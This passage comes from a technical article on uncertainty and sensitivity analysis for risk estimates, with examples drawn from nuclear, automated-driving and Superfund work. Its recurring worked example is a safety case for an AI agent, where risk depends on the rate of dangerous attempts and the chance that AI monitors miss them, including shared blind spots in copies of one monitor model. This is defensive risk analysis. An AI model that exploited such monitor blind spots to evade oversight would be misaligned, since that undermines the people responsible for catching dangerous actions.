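In the worked model, each parameter's mean is $e^{0.978^2/2} = 1.614$ times its median. The mean number of tasks is 161 million, the mean share with a dangerous attempt is $1.61 \times 10^{-7}$, the mean chance of success is 0.081 and the mean miss rate is 0.032. Their product is 0.068, the mean of $R$ calculated earlier. An analyst who needs only the mean can therefore run the formula once on these means and get a more accurate answer than from 10,000 random draws.

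Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use this shortcut in an example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. A car has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively, so the mean estimates of their failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Assuming that the sensors fail independently, putting these means into the formula for the probability that at least two fail gives $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The formula is a sum of products, and the theorem applies to each product because no sensor's probability appears in it twice. The shortcut would fail for a risk formula containing $u^2$, because the mean of $u^2$ in the worked model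 is 2.6 times the square of the mean of $u$.

Which "best estimate" the analyst uses matters in this example. The observed failure rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, though a natural choice, would give a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, less than a fifth of the figure from the means. The mean accounts for the fact that a sensor with no failures in 1,000 trials could still fail sometimes.

The developer in the worked model made a similar choice by using medians as base values. The product of the medians is 0.01, which is the median of $R$. The mean is almost seven times larger, so a reader who takes 0.01 as the expected number of incidents will be misled. The choice also affects one-at-a-time analysis. If the base values were the means, the base result would be 0.068, and raising any single parameter to its 95th percentile would give $R = 0.21$. The claim would then fail all four tests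 that it passed before, even though the formula and the uncertainty are the same.

Joint sampling shows the spread of the risk as well as its mean. A mean of 0.068 could reflect near certainty that the risk is below 0.1, or a small chance that it is very high. Here the mean is at the 84th percentile, so the true risk is more likely than not to be well below it, but there is a 5% chance that it is above 0.25. Whether to judge the safety claim by the mean, a percentile or the exceedance probability is a separate question.

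### Worst cases that are too bad

A cautious analyst might avoid distributions altogether by setting every parameter to its high value. In the worked model this gives $R = 0.01 \times 5^4 = 6.25$, or more than six serious incidents a year. Each high value has only a 5% chance of being too low, so it may seem that 6.25 has roughly the same chance. The joint distribution gives a very different figure:

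| Parameters at their 95th percentile, others at their median | $R$ | Probability that the true $R$ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 50% |
| One | 0.05 | 21% |
| Two | 0.25 | 5% |
| Three | 1.25 | 0.7% |
| Four | 6.25 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

Risk analysts call this compounding conservatism. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the general case for a product of independent inputs. If every input is set to a given upper percentile, the result lands at a higher one, and the gap depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is, and the percentile chosen. For $k$ equally uncertain lognormal inputs, the result lies $\sqrt{k}$ times as many standard deviations above the median as each input does. Four inputs at 1.645 standard deviations (the 95th percentile) therefore put the result at 3.29. Setting only $\sqrt{k}$ of the inputs that high and leaving the rest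 at their medians gives the 95th percentile of the result, which is why two high values are enough in the worked model.

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) proposes two measures of the effect. The first is the stacked result divided by the result at the same percentile of the simulated distribution, which is $6.25 / 0.25 = 25$ in the worked model. The second is the percentile that the stacked result reaches in that distribution, here the 99.95th. Cullen applied the measures to five published simulations and found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases but much less in others.

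Stacking exaggerates the risk most when many parameters are about equally uncertain, as in the worked model, and does little harm when one uncertainty dominates. Suppose the high value of one parameter is still five times its median, but those of the other three are only 1.2 times theirs. The stacked result is then 1.7 times the true 95th percentile, and the risk has a 1.5% chance of exceeding the stacked result.

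Much of the argument about compounding came from the clean-up of hazardous waste sites in the United States. Burmaster and Harris, in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), pointed out that the EPA's goal was for no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed to face a cancer risk above the target after a clean-up. They argued that the agency's guidance prescribed so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups would have to protect people far more than this goal required. They objected that the extra caution was inconsistent with the goal and that no one had decided to add it.

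Viscusi and colleagues (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect at 141 sites and found that risk estimates based on the EPA's conservative values were 27 times those based on mean values. Because the comparison is with the mean rather than a high percentile, the factor of 27 includes any caution the agency intended as well as any it did not. The corresponding ratio in the worked model is 92. The agency's ratio may be lower partly because, according to the EPA, its standard values combine high-end assumptions for some parameters, such as water intake, with averages for others, such as body weight.

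*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a National Academies report, presents the view of several members of an expert committee that the charge of excessive caution goes too far. They note that wider uncertainty raises the mean of a quantity that cannot be negative. If a quantity is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, its mean is 14 times its median. With enough uncertainty, the mean exceeds even the 95th percentile, and stacking 95th percentiles would then understate the mean risk. That is correct, but for a lognormal parameter, the 95th percentile would have to be more than 220 times the median, compared with five times in the worked model.

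A stacked worst case is still useful when it passes, because a risk below 0.1 with all the high values together would let the developer make the claim without sampling anything. Here the stacked risk is 6.25, more than 60 times that threshold. This failure is weak evidence about the claim, because the result would be the same whether the parameters were independent or closely linked.

### Keeping ignorance and chance apart

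So far the simulation has sampled only epistemic uncertainty, since each draw produces a long-run rate $R$. If the developer also wants to know what might happen next year, she has to add chance, which she can do with a two-level simulation. The outer loop draws a set of parameter values and calculates $R$. The inner loop keeps those values fixed and simulates many possible years, drawing the number of incidents in each from a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. A thousand outer draws with a thousand years each make a million simulated years.

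In the worked model, the chance of at least one incident in a year is $1 - e^{-R}$, so this formula can replace the inner loop. The chance is 1% at the median value of $R$, 0.04% at the 5th percentile and 22% at the 95th, and it averages 4.7% over all the outer draws. A simulation that mixed the two levels would produce only the average.

Werling and colleagues consider the distinction helpful but "not crucial", because an analyst can carry both kinds of uncertainty through to a risk estimate. They are right for a single year, since 4.7% is the correct probability however it arises. But over ten years, the chance of at least one incident is 22%, assuming the parameters stay the same. Treating 4.7% as an independent chance each year would give 38%, which is too high because all ten years share the same unknown rate. Incidents therefore cluster in the cases where the rate is high, and more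 cases have none. The expected number of incidents over the ten years is 0.68 either way.

### How reactor studies came to sample jointly

Nuclear engineers adopted these methods because severe reactor accidents are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting them. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated accident probabilities from the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves. Its analysts gave the failure rates lognormal distributions and used Monte Carlo simulation to carry them through fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. They used judgement to set the error factors for health and property damage after a radioactive release. Critics later attacked the study's error bounds.

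The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), or NUREG-1150, assessed five American plants. The commission published a first draft in 1987 and a heavily revised second draft in 1989, then finalised the report after two more peer reviews. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Gorham, Breeding and colleagues, 1993) describes the method. Analysts studied each plant in four stages: how often accidents begin to damage the reactor core, how each accident develops, how much radioactive material escapes, and what harm it does outside the plant. They built fairly fast models for the stages so they could run the whole chain repeatedly, and used Latin hypercube sampling to limit the number of runs.

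Where data were scarce and specialists disagreed, panels of experts supplied the distributions. Separate panels considered questions such as what happens inside the reactor vessel, how much pressure the containment building would face, and how its structure would respond. The analysts trained the experts in giving probabilities before asking for them. Each set of sampled values produced its own curve of how often accidents would exceed each level of harm. Plotted together, the curves formed a family like the one at level 5 of Paté-Cornell's ladder.

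NUREG-1150 thus sampled much more of the chain than WASH-1400, but Gorham and colleagues state that the overall assessment covered uncertainty in the first three stages and excluded uncertainty in the consequences. The spread of its results therefore reflects uncertainty about how much radioactive material would escape, but not about how much harm a given release would do. Fixing one of the four parameters in the worked model at its median would be a similar omission. It would lower the apparent chance that $R$ is above 0.1 from 12% to about 9%, and the 95th percentile from 0.25 to 0.16.

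## Measuring how much the parameters interact

The safety claim in the worked model has a 12% chance of being false, but that figure does not show which of the four parameters the developer should study next, because they all change in every draw. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of the result among the parameters and their combinations. Its main measures are two indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'.

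### First-order and total indices

The first-order index of a parameter $x_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\left(E[R \mid x_i]\right)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Here $E[R \mid x_i]$ is the mean of $R$ when $x_i$ is fixed and the other parameters vary. Saltelli and colleagues explain that, if the parameters are independent, the index is the share of the variance that the analyst can expect to remove by learning $x_i$. They trace the measure to the statistician Karl Pearson, who proposed it in 1905.

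The total index reverses the situation. The analyst learns every parameter except $x_i$, and the index is the share of the variance that remains on average:

$$S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}\left(E[R \mid x_{\sim i}]\right)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

$x_{\sim i}$ means all parameters other than $x_i$. If $x_i$ does not interact with any other parameter, the two indices are equal. Otherwise the total index is larger, because it also includes every interaction that involves $x_i$.

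Both indices have simple formulas in the worked model. The mean of $u^2$ is 2.60 times the square of the mean of $u$, and the same ratio, $c$, applies to the other three parameters. Measured in units of the squared mean of $R$, the variance of a product of $m$ of these parameters is $c^m - 1$. Therefore

$$S_i = \frac{c - 1}{c^4 - 1} = \frac{1.60}{45.0} = 0.036 \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{c^3 - 1}{c^4 - 1} = 1 - \frac{16.7}{45.0} = 0.63$$

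The four first-order indices add up to 0.14, so about 86% of the variance comes from interactions. Interactions between two parameters account for 34% of the variance, those between three for 37% and the one between all four for 15%. The total indices add up to 2.5 because each interaction counts once for every parameter in it. These figures again ignore the cap on $s$ and $u$, which lowers the variance by about 8% and barely changes the indices.

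Measuring the miss rate $u$ would matter a great deal for the safety claim, even though its index is only 0.036. The chance that the claim is false would be 9% if the developer learned that $u$ was exactly 0.02, its base value, and 34% if she learned that it was 0.1. The index is low because it averages over very different changes in the variance of $R$. Learning that $u$ was 0.02 would cut the variance to a seventh of its current value, while learning that it was 0.1 would raise the variance to 3.6 times its current value, because a high miss rate magnifies the uncertainty in everything else. There is an 84% chance that learning $u$ would reduce the variance, but the large increases in the other cases offset most of the reduction.

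### Estimating the indices by simulation

Most risk models have no closed form, so analysts estimate the indices with a sampling scheme called pick-freeze:

1. Draw two independent samples, A and B, each with $N$ sets of parameter values.
2. For each parameter $x_i$, make a hybrid sample by copying A and replacing only the values of $x_i$ with those from B.
3. Run the model on A, on B and on every hybrid. With $k$ parameters this takes $N(k+2)$ runs, or $6N$ for the worked model.
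4. Calculate the indices from the results.

If $y_j^A$, $y_j^B$ and $y_j^{(i)}$ are the results for set $j$ in A, in B and in the hybrid for $x_i$, and $\hat{V}$ is the estimated variance, common estimators are

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{N\hat{V}}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j^B\left(y_j^{(i)} - y_j^A\right) \qquad \hat{S}_{Ti} = \frac{1}{2N\hat{V}}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(y_j^A - y_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

Set $j$ in B and set $j$ in the hybrid share only $x_i$, so their results are correlated only to the extent that $x_i$ affects the result by itself. Set $j$ in A and set $j$ in the hybrid differ only in $x_i$, so comparing them gives the effect of a one-at-a-time change from a random starting point, as in the Morris method.

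The number of model runs required can be a serious obstacle. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* tested several estimators on a model of metal strength with ten inputs. With nearly 1,000 runs, pick-freeze gave fairly reliable but imprecise estimates. The paper also used 1,000 runs to fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and calculated the indices from it. These indices matched those from a Fourier-based method that used two million runs of the model itself.

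The worked model takes little compute to run, but the variance of $R$ is hard to estimate by simulation. About half of it comes from the draws with more than 21 incidents a year, which make up one draw in 22,000. Even with $s$ and $u$ capped at 1, a simulation would need roughly 100 million draws to estimate the variance to within 10%. An analyst who used 10,000 draws would probably get none of these rare draws, and the indices would change from one simulation to the next.

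### Why the answer depends on the scale

The logarithm of $R$ is a sum of four terms with equal variances, so on the log scale each parameter has first-order and total indices of 0.25, and the parameters do not interact.

Both sets of indices are right, because they measure different effects. Doubling the miss rate always doubles the risk, so it adds the same amount to $\ln R$ whatever the other values are. In incidents per year, the size of the increase depends on the other three parameters. The logarithmic scale suits someone who wants to know by what factor the estimate might be wrong, and the original scale suits someone planning for the number of incidents. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that Sobol indices stay the same only under linear changes of scale, such as counting incidents per decade instead of per year.

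The change can alter practical conclusions. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, ran a model of a German repository for high-level radioactive waste 3,000 times, varying 31 parameters. The 25 highest peak doses (0.83% of the runs) accounted for half the variance. For part of the simulated period, the volume of brine trapped in the salt seemed to explain less than 4% of the variance in the dose, hardly more than unimportant parameters did. When Becker compressed the high doses before the analysis, the brine volume explained 32% to 44%.

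Becker also warned against simply taking logarithms, because a thousandfold change then has the same weight whether the dose is negligible or close to the legal limit. Near the limit, even a factor of two matters. The transformations in the study therefore compress high doses while keeping very low ones close to zero. The logarithm has the same weakness in the worked model, where it gives a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 incidents a year as much weight as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, although only the second crosses the threshold.

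The exceedance probability avoids the problem. $R$ is above 0.1 exactly when $\ln R$ is above $\ln 0.1$, so the same draws break the claim on either scale and the probability is 12% on both. The analyst can also calculate Sobol indices for the yes-or-no result, coded as 1 if the claim fails and 0 if it holds:

| Result analysed | First-order index of each parameter | Total index of each parameter | Variance from interactions |
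|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 0.036 | 0.63 | 86% |
| $\ln R$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Whether $R$ is above 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 55% |

The parameters interact again in the last row because a higher miss rate makes the claim false only if the other parameters have already brought the risk close enough to the threshold. The indices in this row are the most relevant of the three sets to a safety case. They are also much easier to estimate than those for $R$, because each draw gives either 0 or 1 and so no single draw can dominate the estimate.

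### Comparing whole distributions

Variance can miss effects that an analyst would care about. *Moment Independent Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola, 2012) gives an example in which one input has a first-order index of zero because the average result is the same whatever the input's value. Learning that value is still informative because it changes the shape of the distribution of results.

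Borgonovo's delta measures the change in the whole distribution:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,E_{x_i}\!\left[\int \left|f(r) - f(r \mid x_i)\right| dr\right]$$

The function $f(r)$ is the probability density of the risk before the analyst learns $x_i$, and $f(r \mid x_i)$ is the density afterwards. The integral is the area between the two curves. Half that area is the largest change in the probability of any statement about the risk, such as "$R$ is above 0.1". Delta is the average of this half-area over the possible values of $x_i$. It is zero if learning the parameter never changes the distribution of the risk, and it cannot exceed 1.

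Each parameter in the worked model has a delta of about 0.18 for both $R$ and $\ln R$, because delta does not depend on the scale. This matters when the original results are too spread out to analyse directly. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014) explain in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* that transforming the results can make estimates converge when they otherwise would not, but the analyst may draw misleading conclusions if the measure changes with the scale.

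Delta can also rank parameters differently from Sobol indices. In the metal-strength model, Sobol indices ranked one input third, while delta ranked it second. But delta is harder to interpret than a share of variance, and it doesn't show which parameters interact.

### Dividing the interactions fairly

The first-order index leaves out interactions and the total index counts them more than once, so neither gives shares that add up to 100% when parameters interact. Shapley values do. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For the variance of a risk estimate, the formula is

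$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{k-1}{|w|}^{-1}\left[v(w \cup \{i\}) - v(w)\right] \qquad v(w) = \frac{\text{Var}\left(E[R \mid x_w]\right)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

The sum covers every group $w$ of parameters that excludes $x_i$, $|w|$ is the number of parameters in the group, and $v(w)$ is the share of the variance that the analyst expects to remove by learning the whole group. Suppose the developer in the worked model learns the parameters one after another:

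| Order in which she learns a parameter | Further share of the variance removed |
|---|---|
| First | 3.6% |
| Second | 9.3% |
| Third | 24.2% |
| Fourth | 63.0% |

A parameter's first-order index is its contribution if she learns it first, and its total index is its contribution if she learns it last. The Shapley value averages its contribution over all possible orders. Each parameter appears in each position equally often, so each gets 25%. When the parameters are independent, this splits every interaction equally among the parameters involved.

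Shapley values also add up to the total when the parameters are dependent, which is why *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* recommends considering them in that case. However, a parameter's Shapley value does not show how much of it comes from interaction. The 25% would be the same if the parameters did not interact at all, as the logarithmic scale shows.

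### Sorting the draws by whether the claim holds

In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst runs an ordinary simulation and separates the draws in which the claim holds from those in which it fails. She then compares each parameter's values in the two groups, often with a statistical test based on the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If a parameter's values are distributed similarly in both groups, that parameter has little effect by itself on whether the claim holds.

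In the worked model, the geometric mean of each parameter is 2.3 times its base value in draws where the claim fails and 0.9 times in the others. Comparing parameters separately can miss the combinations that matter, so the analyst also looks at pairs and larger groups. The claim fails in 28% of the draws where $s$ is more than twice its base value, and in 56% of the draws where both $s$ and $u$ are more than twice their base values.

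In 83% of the failing draws, no parameter exceeds its break-even value of ten times the base value. The one-at-a-time analysis misses these failures because it checks only whether each assumption could defeat the claim by itself.

Filtering needs no extra runs and, unlike the indices, identifies particular combinations. But it needs enough failing draws. A simulation of 10,000 draws from the worked model contains about 1,200 failing draws, but would contain about one if the claim had one chance in 10,000 of being false.

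### Local and global analysis of an automated car

Werling and colleagues use local and global analysis for different purposes in their safety framework for automated driving. Local analysis measures how the risk changes around one value of an input. They consider it especially suitable for design parameters that engineers set, such as the threshold at which a safety mechanism reacts, because these are not uncertain. They use global analysis for the uncertain inputs.

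Their example is a traffic jam in which something from the next lane partly blocks the car's path. They drew 100,000 samples from a joint model of the traffic, the sensors and the car's braking. In this scenario, the estimated probability of an injury at one of the two highest of three severity levels was $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±20%. The scenario occurs 0.02 times an hour, so the estimated rate was $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ such injuries an hour, roughly ten times the budget for all scenarios together.

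Werling and colleagues then looked for the source of the risk with scatter plots and a chart that traces all the values in each sample. The car's own speed was the main source. At higher speeds, the sensors detected the obstacle at shorter distances and the car needed more room to stop, so collisions were more frequent and more severe. More precise control of the car would hardly have reduced the risk.

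They rejected a lower general speed limit because drivers could then rarely have used the system. Fleet data showed that congestion in the next lane caused the intrusions, so they limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic beside it. They had found the problem through global analysis, but local analysis was enough to set this limit. They chose a value that met the safety budget without making the system less available.

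The example shows how the methods fit together, but it is not evidence about the safety of BMW's car, because Werling and colleagues chose its numbers for clarity rather than realism. They rank the inputs by eye here, and recommend variance-based indices when there are too many inputs for that.

### Which inputs decide whether AI progress accelerates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies Sobol indices to a yes-or-no result, namely whether AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone, with computing power and the number of human researchers fixed. In its model, this requires two ratios to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio compares how fast AI comes to need less computing power for a given task with how fast research effort grows. The capability ratio compares growth in the share of research tasks that AI can perform with growth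 in research effort.

Tadepalli gave six inputs independent distributions and took 200,000 draws. The efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56% of them, the capability ratio in 85% and both in 49%. The indices below measure how far each input explains whether both do:

| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Growth of research effort | 0.11 |
| Spread of research work across short and long tasks | 0.02 |
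| How easily one research task can substitute for another | 0.02 |
| Share of capability progress due to software | 0.01 |
| Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete | 0.00 |

Efficiency progress alone explains 45% of the variance, and the other five inputs together explain 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. Adding this to the 45% gives efficiency progress a total index of 0.76. Treating the other five inputs as one block gives efficiency progress a Shapley value of about 0.6.

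One-at-a-time analysis would also miss that the condition on the capability ratio fails in 15% of the draws. The ratio's base value is 3.45, and moving any one input to the unfavourable end of its range leaves it at 1.3 or more, so the condition still holds. Moving just two inputs, the spread of task lengths and the ease of substitution, to their unfavourable ends lowers the ratio to 0.53.

Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input distributions are only meant to span the published evidence. The indices call for the same caution because they depend on how wide those distributions are. The distribution for efficiency progress combines four published estimates, of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year on a logarithmic scale. Its width is an average of the estimates' margins of error and leaves out the disagreement between them. The lowest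 estimate is nearly six standard deviations below the median, so the simulation practically excludes it. A wider distribution would probably make efficiency progress even more dominant, which supports the ranking but makes the figure of 45% less certain.

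## Uncertainties that are not independent

Tadepalli's simulation drew its six inputs independently, and the worked model has so far done the same with its four parameters. Joint sampling does not require independence. Analysts often assume it because they have no estimate of how the parameters are related, but this amounts to estimating the correlation as zero. If that estimate is wrong, it can reverse the conclusion about a safety claim.

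In the worked model, the uncertainties in $s$, the chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds, and $u$, the miss rate, may not be independent. If the developer has underestimated the agent's capability, both are probably too low.

### Correlated capability and monitoring

Suppose the logarithms of $s$ and $u$ have a correlation of 0.7. For each draw, the computer generates two independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. It uses $z_1$ for $s$ and a mixture of the two for $u$:

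$$z_u = 0.7\,z_1 + \sqrt{1 - 0.7^2}\;z_2$$

The mixture is also standard normal, so $u$ keeps exactly the distribution it had before. What changes is how often high values of $s$ and $u$ occur in the same draw. The variance of $\ln R$ gains a term for the correlation:

$$\sigma_R^2 = 4 \times 0.978^2 + 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.978^2 = 5.4 \times 0.978^2$$

This makes $\sigma_R$ 2.27 instead of 1.96, and the other results follow from the same lognormal formulas as before:

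| Result | $s$ and $u$ independent | $s$ and $u$ correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Median of $R$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean of $R$ | 0.068 | 0.13 |
| 95th percentile of $R$ | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Probability that $R$ is above 0.1 | 12% | 16% |
| Probability that $R$ is above 1 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The mean almost doubles and crosses the threshold of 0.1. A correlation of about 0.4 would have been enough to cross it. Capping $s$ and $u$ at 1 lowers the mean by about 3%, to 0.129, still above the threshold.

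The exceedance probability rises much less, and even perfect correlation would raise it only to 17%. The correlation mostly makes bad cases worse, because the highest values of $s$ now tend to multiply the highest values of $u$. If the risk model were a sum, correlation would widen the distribution of the risk but not change its mean.

One-at-a-time analysis would give the same results as before. Raising $s$ to 0.25 and leaving $u$ at 0.02 still gives $R = 0.05$, so the claim passes. But if a developer who believes in the correlation learned that $s$ was 0.25, she would raise her median for the miss rate $u$ to about 0.062 and see only a 5% chance that it was as low as 0.02. With $s$ at 0.25 and $u$ at 0.062, $R$ is 0.15 and the claim fails. The one-at-a-time pass therefore relies on a combination of values that she considers unlikely.

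Correlation also changes which parameter is most worth studying. On the logarithmic scale, the first-order indices of $s$ and $u$ each rise from 0.25 to 0.54, because learning one now also reveals something about the other. Those of $n$ and $a$ each fall to 0.19. The four first-order indices add up to 1.44, so they are no longer shares of the variance. The total index of $s$ falls to 0.09, well below its first-order index, because someone who already knows $u$ has less to learn from $s$. The Shapley values are 31% each for $s$ and $u$ and 19% each for $n$ and $a$.

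Some dependence lowers the risk. Touzet and colleagues give the example of advances in AI that help both cyber attackers and defenders. In the worked model, a larger deployment would expose the monitor to more real attempts, which the developer could use to improve it. With a correlation of −0.7 between $n$ and $u$, and no other correlations, the mean would fall to 0.035. Adding correlations therefore does not always make a model more cautious, and an analyst needs to justify each one by explaining where the dependence comes from.

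### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or flaw defeats several safeguards at once. A faulty software update might stop two monitors from receiving the agent's logs, or an attack might use a technique that neither monitor recognises. Using copies of one AI model as separate monitors makes such failures more likely.

Suppose the developer adds a second monitor, and each monitor misses 2% of dangerous attempts. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.04% of attempts. Engineers often allow for common causes with a beta factor, the fraction of each safeguard's failures that also affects the other. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the chance that both monitors miss is

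$$0.1 \times 0.02 + (0.9 \times 0.02)^2 = 0.0023$$

That is almost six times the figure for independent misses. The common cause accounts for 86% of the total, so reducing either monitor's individual failures would barely lower it.

Engineers try to avoid common causes of failure by making safeguards different from one another. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have little doubt that such diversity makes systems more reliable, but they say the improvement is very difficult to quantify because nobody can simply assume that failures are independent. A second, different monitor therefore probably improves safety a good deal, but adds less to the confidence that a safety case can justify.

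### One unknown number in several places

Two safeguards can also be dependent when no event ever affects both. Suppose the developer's two monitors are of the same type and have the same true miss rate $u$, which she doesn't know. Once $u$ is fixed, their misses are independent and the chance that both miss is $u^2$. But if $u$ is higher than she thinks, it is higher for both. Averaging over her uncertainty gives

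$$E[u^2] = E[u]^2 + \text{Var}(u) = 0.00104 + 0.00167 = 0.0027$$

If the two monitors had separate miss rates with independent uncertainties, the mean chance that both miss would be $E[u]^2 = 0.00104$. Sharing one unknown rate makes this mean 2.6 times larger and raises the 95th percentile from 0.4% to 1%. For three monitors that share one rate, the mean chance that all of them miss is about 16 times the figure for independent rates.

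Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out this effect in 1981, and nuclear analysts call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. The usual mistake in a simulation is to draw a separate value of $u$ for each monitor instead of drawing $u$ once and using it for both.

More testing would remove this dependence. If a very large trial established that $u$ was exactly 0.02, the chance that both monitors miss would be 0.0004, provided there were no common cause. The trial would not remove a common cause, which makes misses coincide even when the developer knows both rates exactly. An analyst who confuses the two may expect testing to remove a common cause when only a design change can.

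*How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017), a paper from South Korea's nuclear safety institute, explains how the correlation arises in reactor studies. Analysts estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, so an error in the data affects the estimate for every component of that type. Ignoring the correlation makes both the mean risk and its uncertainty look too small. It can also make some combinations of failures look so improbable that the software discards them before the final calculation.

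For whole plants, though, Choi reports that accounting for the correlation has made very little difference to the results. Many different kinds of failure contribute to the risk of core damage, and only some combinations contain the same type of component twice. Plants also collect their own data, which reduces the number of components that share an estimate. In guidance that Choi summarises, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks analysts to check whether the correlation matters in the most important accident sequences. If it doesn't, they can calculate the mean from the separate means. The correlation may matter more in a safety case for an AI agent. If the case relies on two or three similar monitors to stop every attempt, there is only one important sequence, and the monitors' shared miss rate affects it directly.

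### Experts who lean one way

Expert judgement can link parameters that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose one optimistic expert supplied all four medians in the worked model. If her estimate of the miss rate is too low, her other three estimates probably are as well. A correlation of 0.3 between the logarithms of every pair of parameters would raise the mean of $R$ to about 0.36 and the exceedance probability to 20%. This weak correlation has a larger effect than the strong one between $s$ and $u$ because it applies to six pairs instead of one.

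In the extreme case, where all four parameters rise and fall together, the 95th percentile of $R$ is 6.25, which equals the stacked worst case. The chance that the true risk exceeds this value is then 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 2,000 when the parameters are independent.

Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to calibrate their probabilities and choosing diverse panels, so that individual biases average out. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Combining different experts' answers at random within a draw does not help either, because optimistic and pessimistic answers then cancel out. Some models of AI-assisted cyber attacks avoid this cancellation by using one expert's answers throughout each draw.

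The same problem can affect panels of AI models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which panel members revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the others' reasons. They value the method because other people can reproduce its results. But if every panel member runs on the same model, they will all share its bias, which will recur each time the exercise is repeated.

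### Conditional probabilities and Bayesian networks

The most direct remedy is to replace a probability with a conditional one. The chance that two monitors both miss an attempt is always

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

whatever the source of the dependence. The developer can estimate the last term by running the second monitor on staged attempts that the first has missed. If the second misses 30% of them, the chance that both miss is $0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$, which is 15 times the figure for independent misses. The difficulty is collecting enough cases. A thousand staged attempts would leave only about twenty for the second monitor.

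A Bayesian network organises many conditional probabilities in a diagram. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow leads from one node to another whose probabilities depend on it. In the worked model, a node for the agent's true capability could have arrows to both $s$ and $u$. Suppose there is an 80% chance that capability is as expected, with $s = 0.05$ and $u = 0.02$, and a 20% chance that it is high, with $s = 0.25$ and $u = 0.1$. The mean of $s \times u$ is then

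$$0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.0058$$

Multiplying the separate means, 0.09 and 0.036, would give 0.0032, which is little more than half as much.

In the network, evidence about one parameter can also change the estimate of another. Suppose the monitor misses three of twenty staged attempts. That result is about 29 times more likely with a miss rate of 0.1 than with one of 0.02, so the probability of high capability rises from 20% to 88%. The mean of $s$ rises from 0.09 to 0.23, although nobody has tested whether the agent's attempts succeed. A simulation with independent parameters would update the miss rate but leave $s$ unchanged.

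Touzet and colleagues like Bayesian networks because they make a model's assumptions open to inspection, but warn that the arrows are a strong assumption that is hard to validate. The updating in this example depends on high capability being the only reason the monitor might perform badly. If the cause were instead poor training data, the three misses would be no evidence about $s$.

### Copulas

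A copula describes how parameters vary together without specifying a cause. It links their percentiles, so an analyst can choose each parameter's distribution separately from the dependence between them. She draws a set of linked percentiles from the copula, then converts each into a value using that parameter's distribution. The correlated version of the worked model uses a Gaussian copula, which takes its percentiles from correlated, normally distributed numbers.

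Two copulas with the same correlation can behave very differently in extreme cases. With the Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.7, if $s$ is in its top 5%, $u$ has a 39% chance of being in its top 5% as well. If $s$ is in its top 0.1%, the chance that $u$ is in its top 0.1% is only about 15%, and this chance falls towards zero as the values become more extreme. With Student's t copula, the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, the chance stays at about 45% however extreme the values are.

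The two are hard to tell apart using ordinary data, because they differ most in cases that almost never occur. Touzet and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing a copula as one of the method's drawbacks. They consider copulas useful where failures may cascade, for example when several AI agents tend to fail together. They also cite a proposal by Perrier (2025) to combine copulas with Markov chains, in which the outcome of each stage of a process affects the next.

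### Bounds that need no assumption

Without good evidence about dependence, an analyst can calculate the best and worst results that any dependence would allow. If two monitors each miss 2% of attempts, the chance that both miss the same attempt is between zero and 2%. It is 2% when they always miss the same attempts, in which case the second monitor adds nothing.

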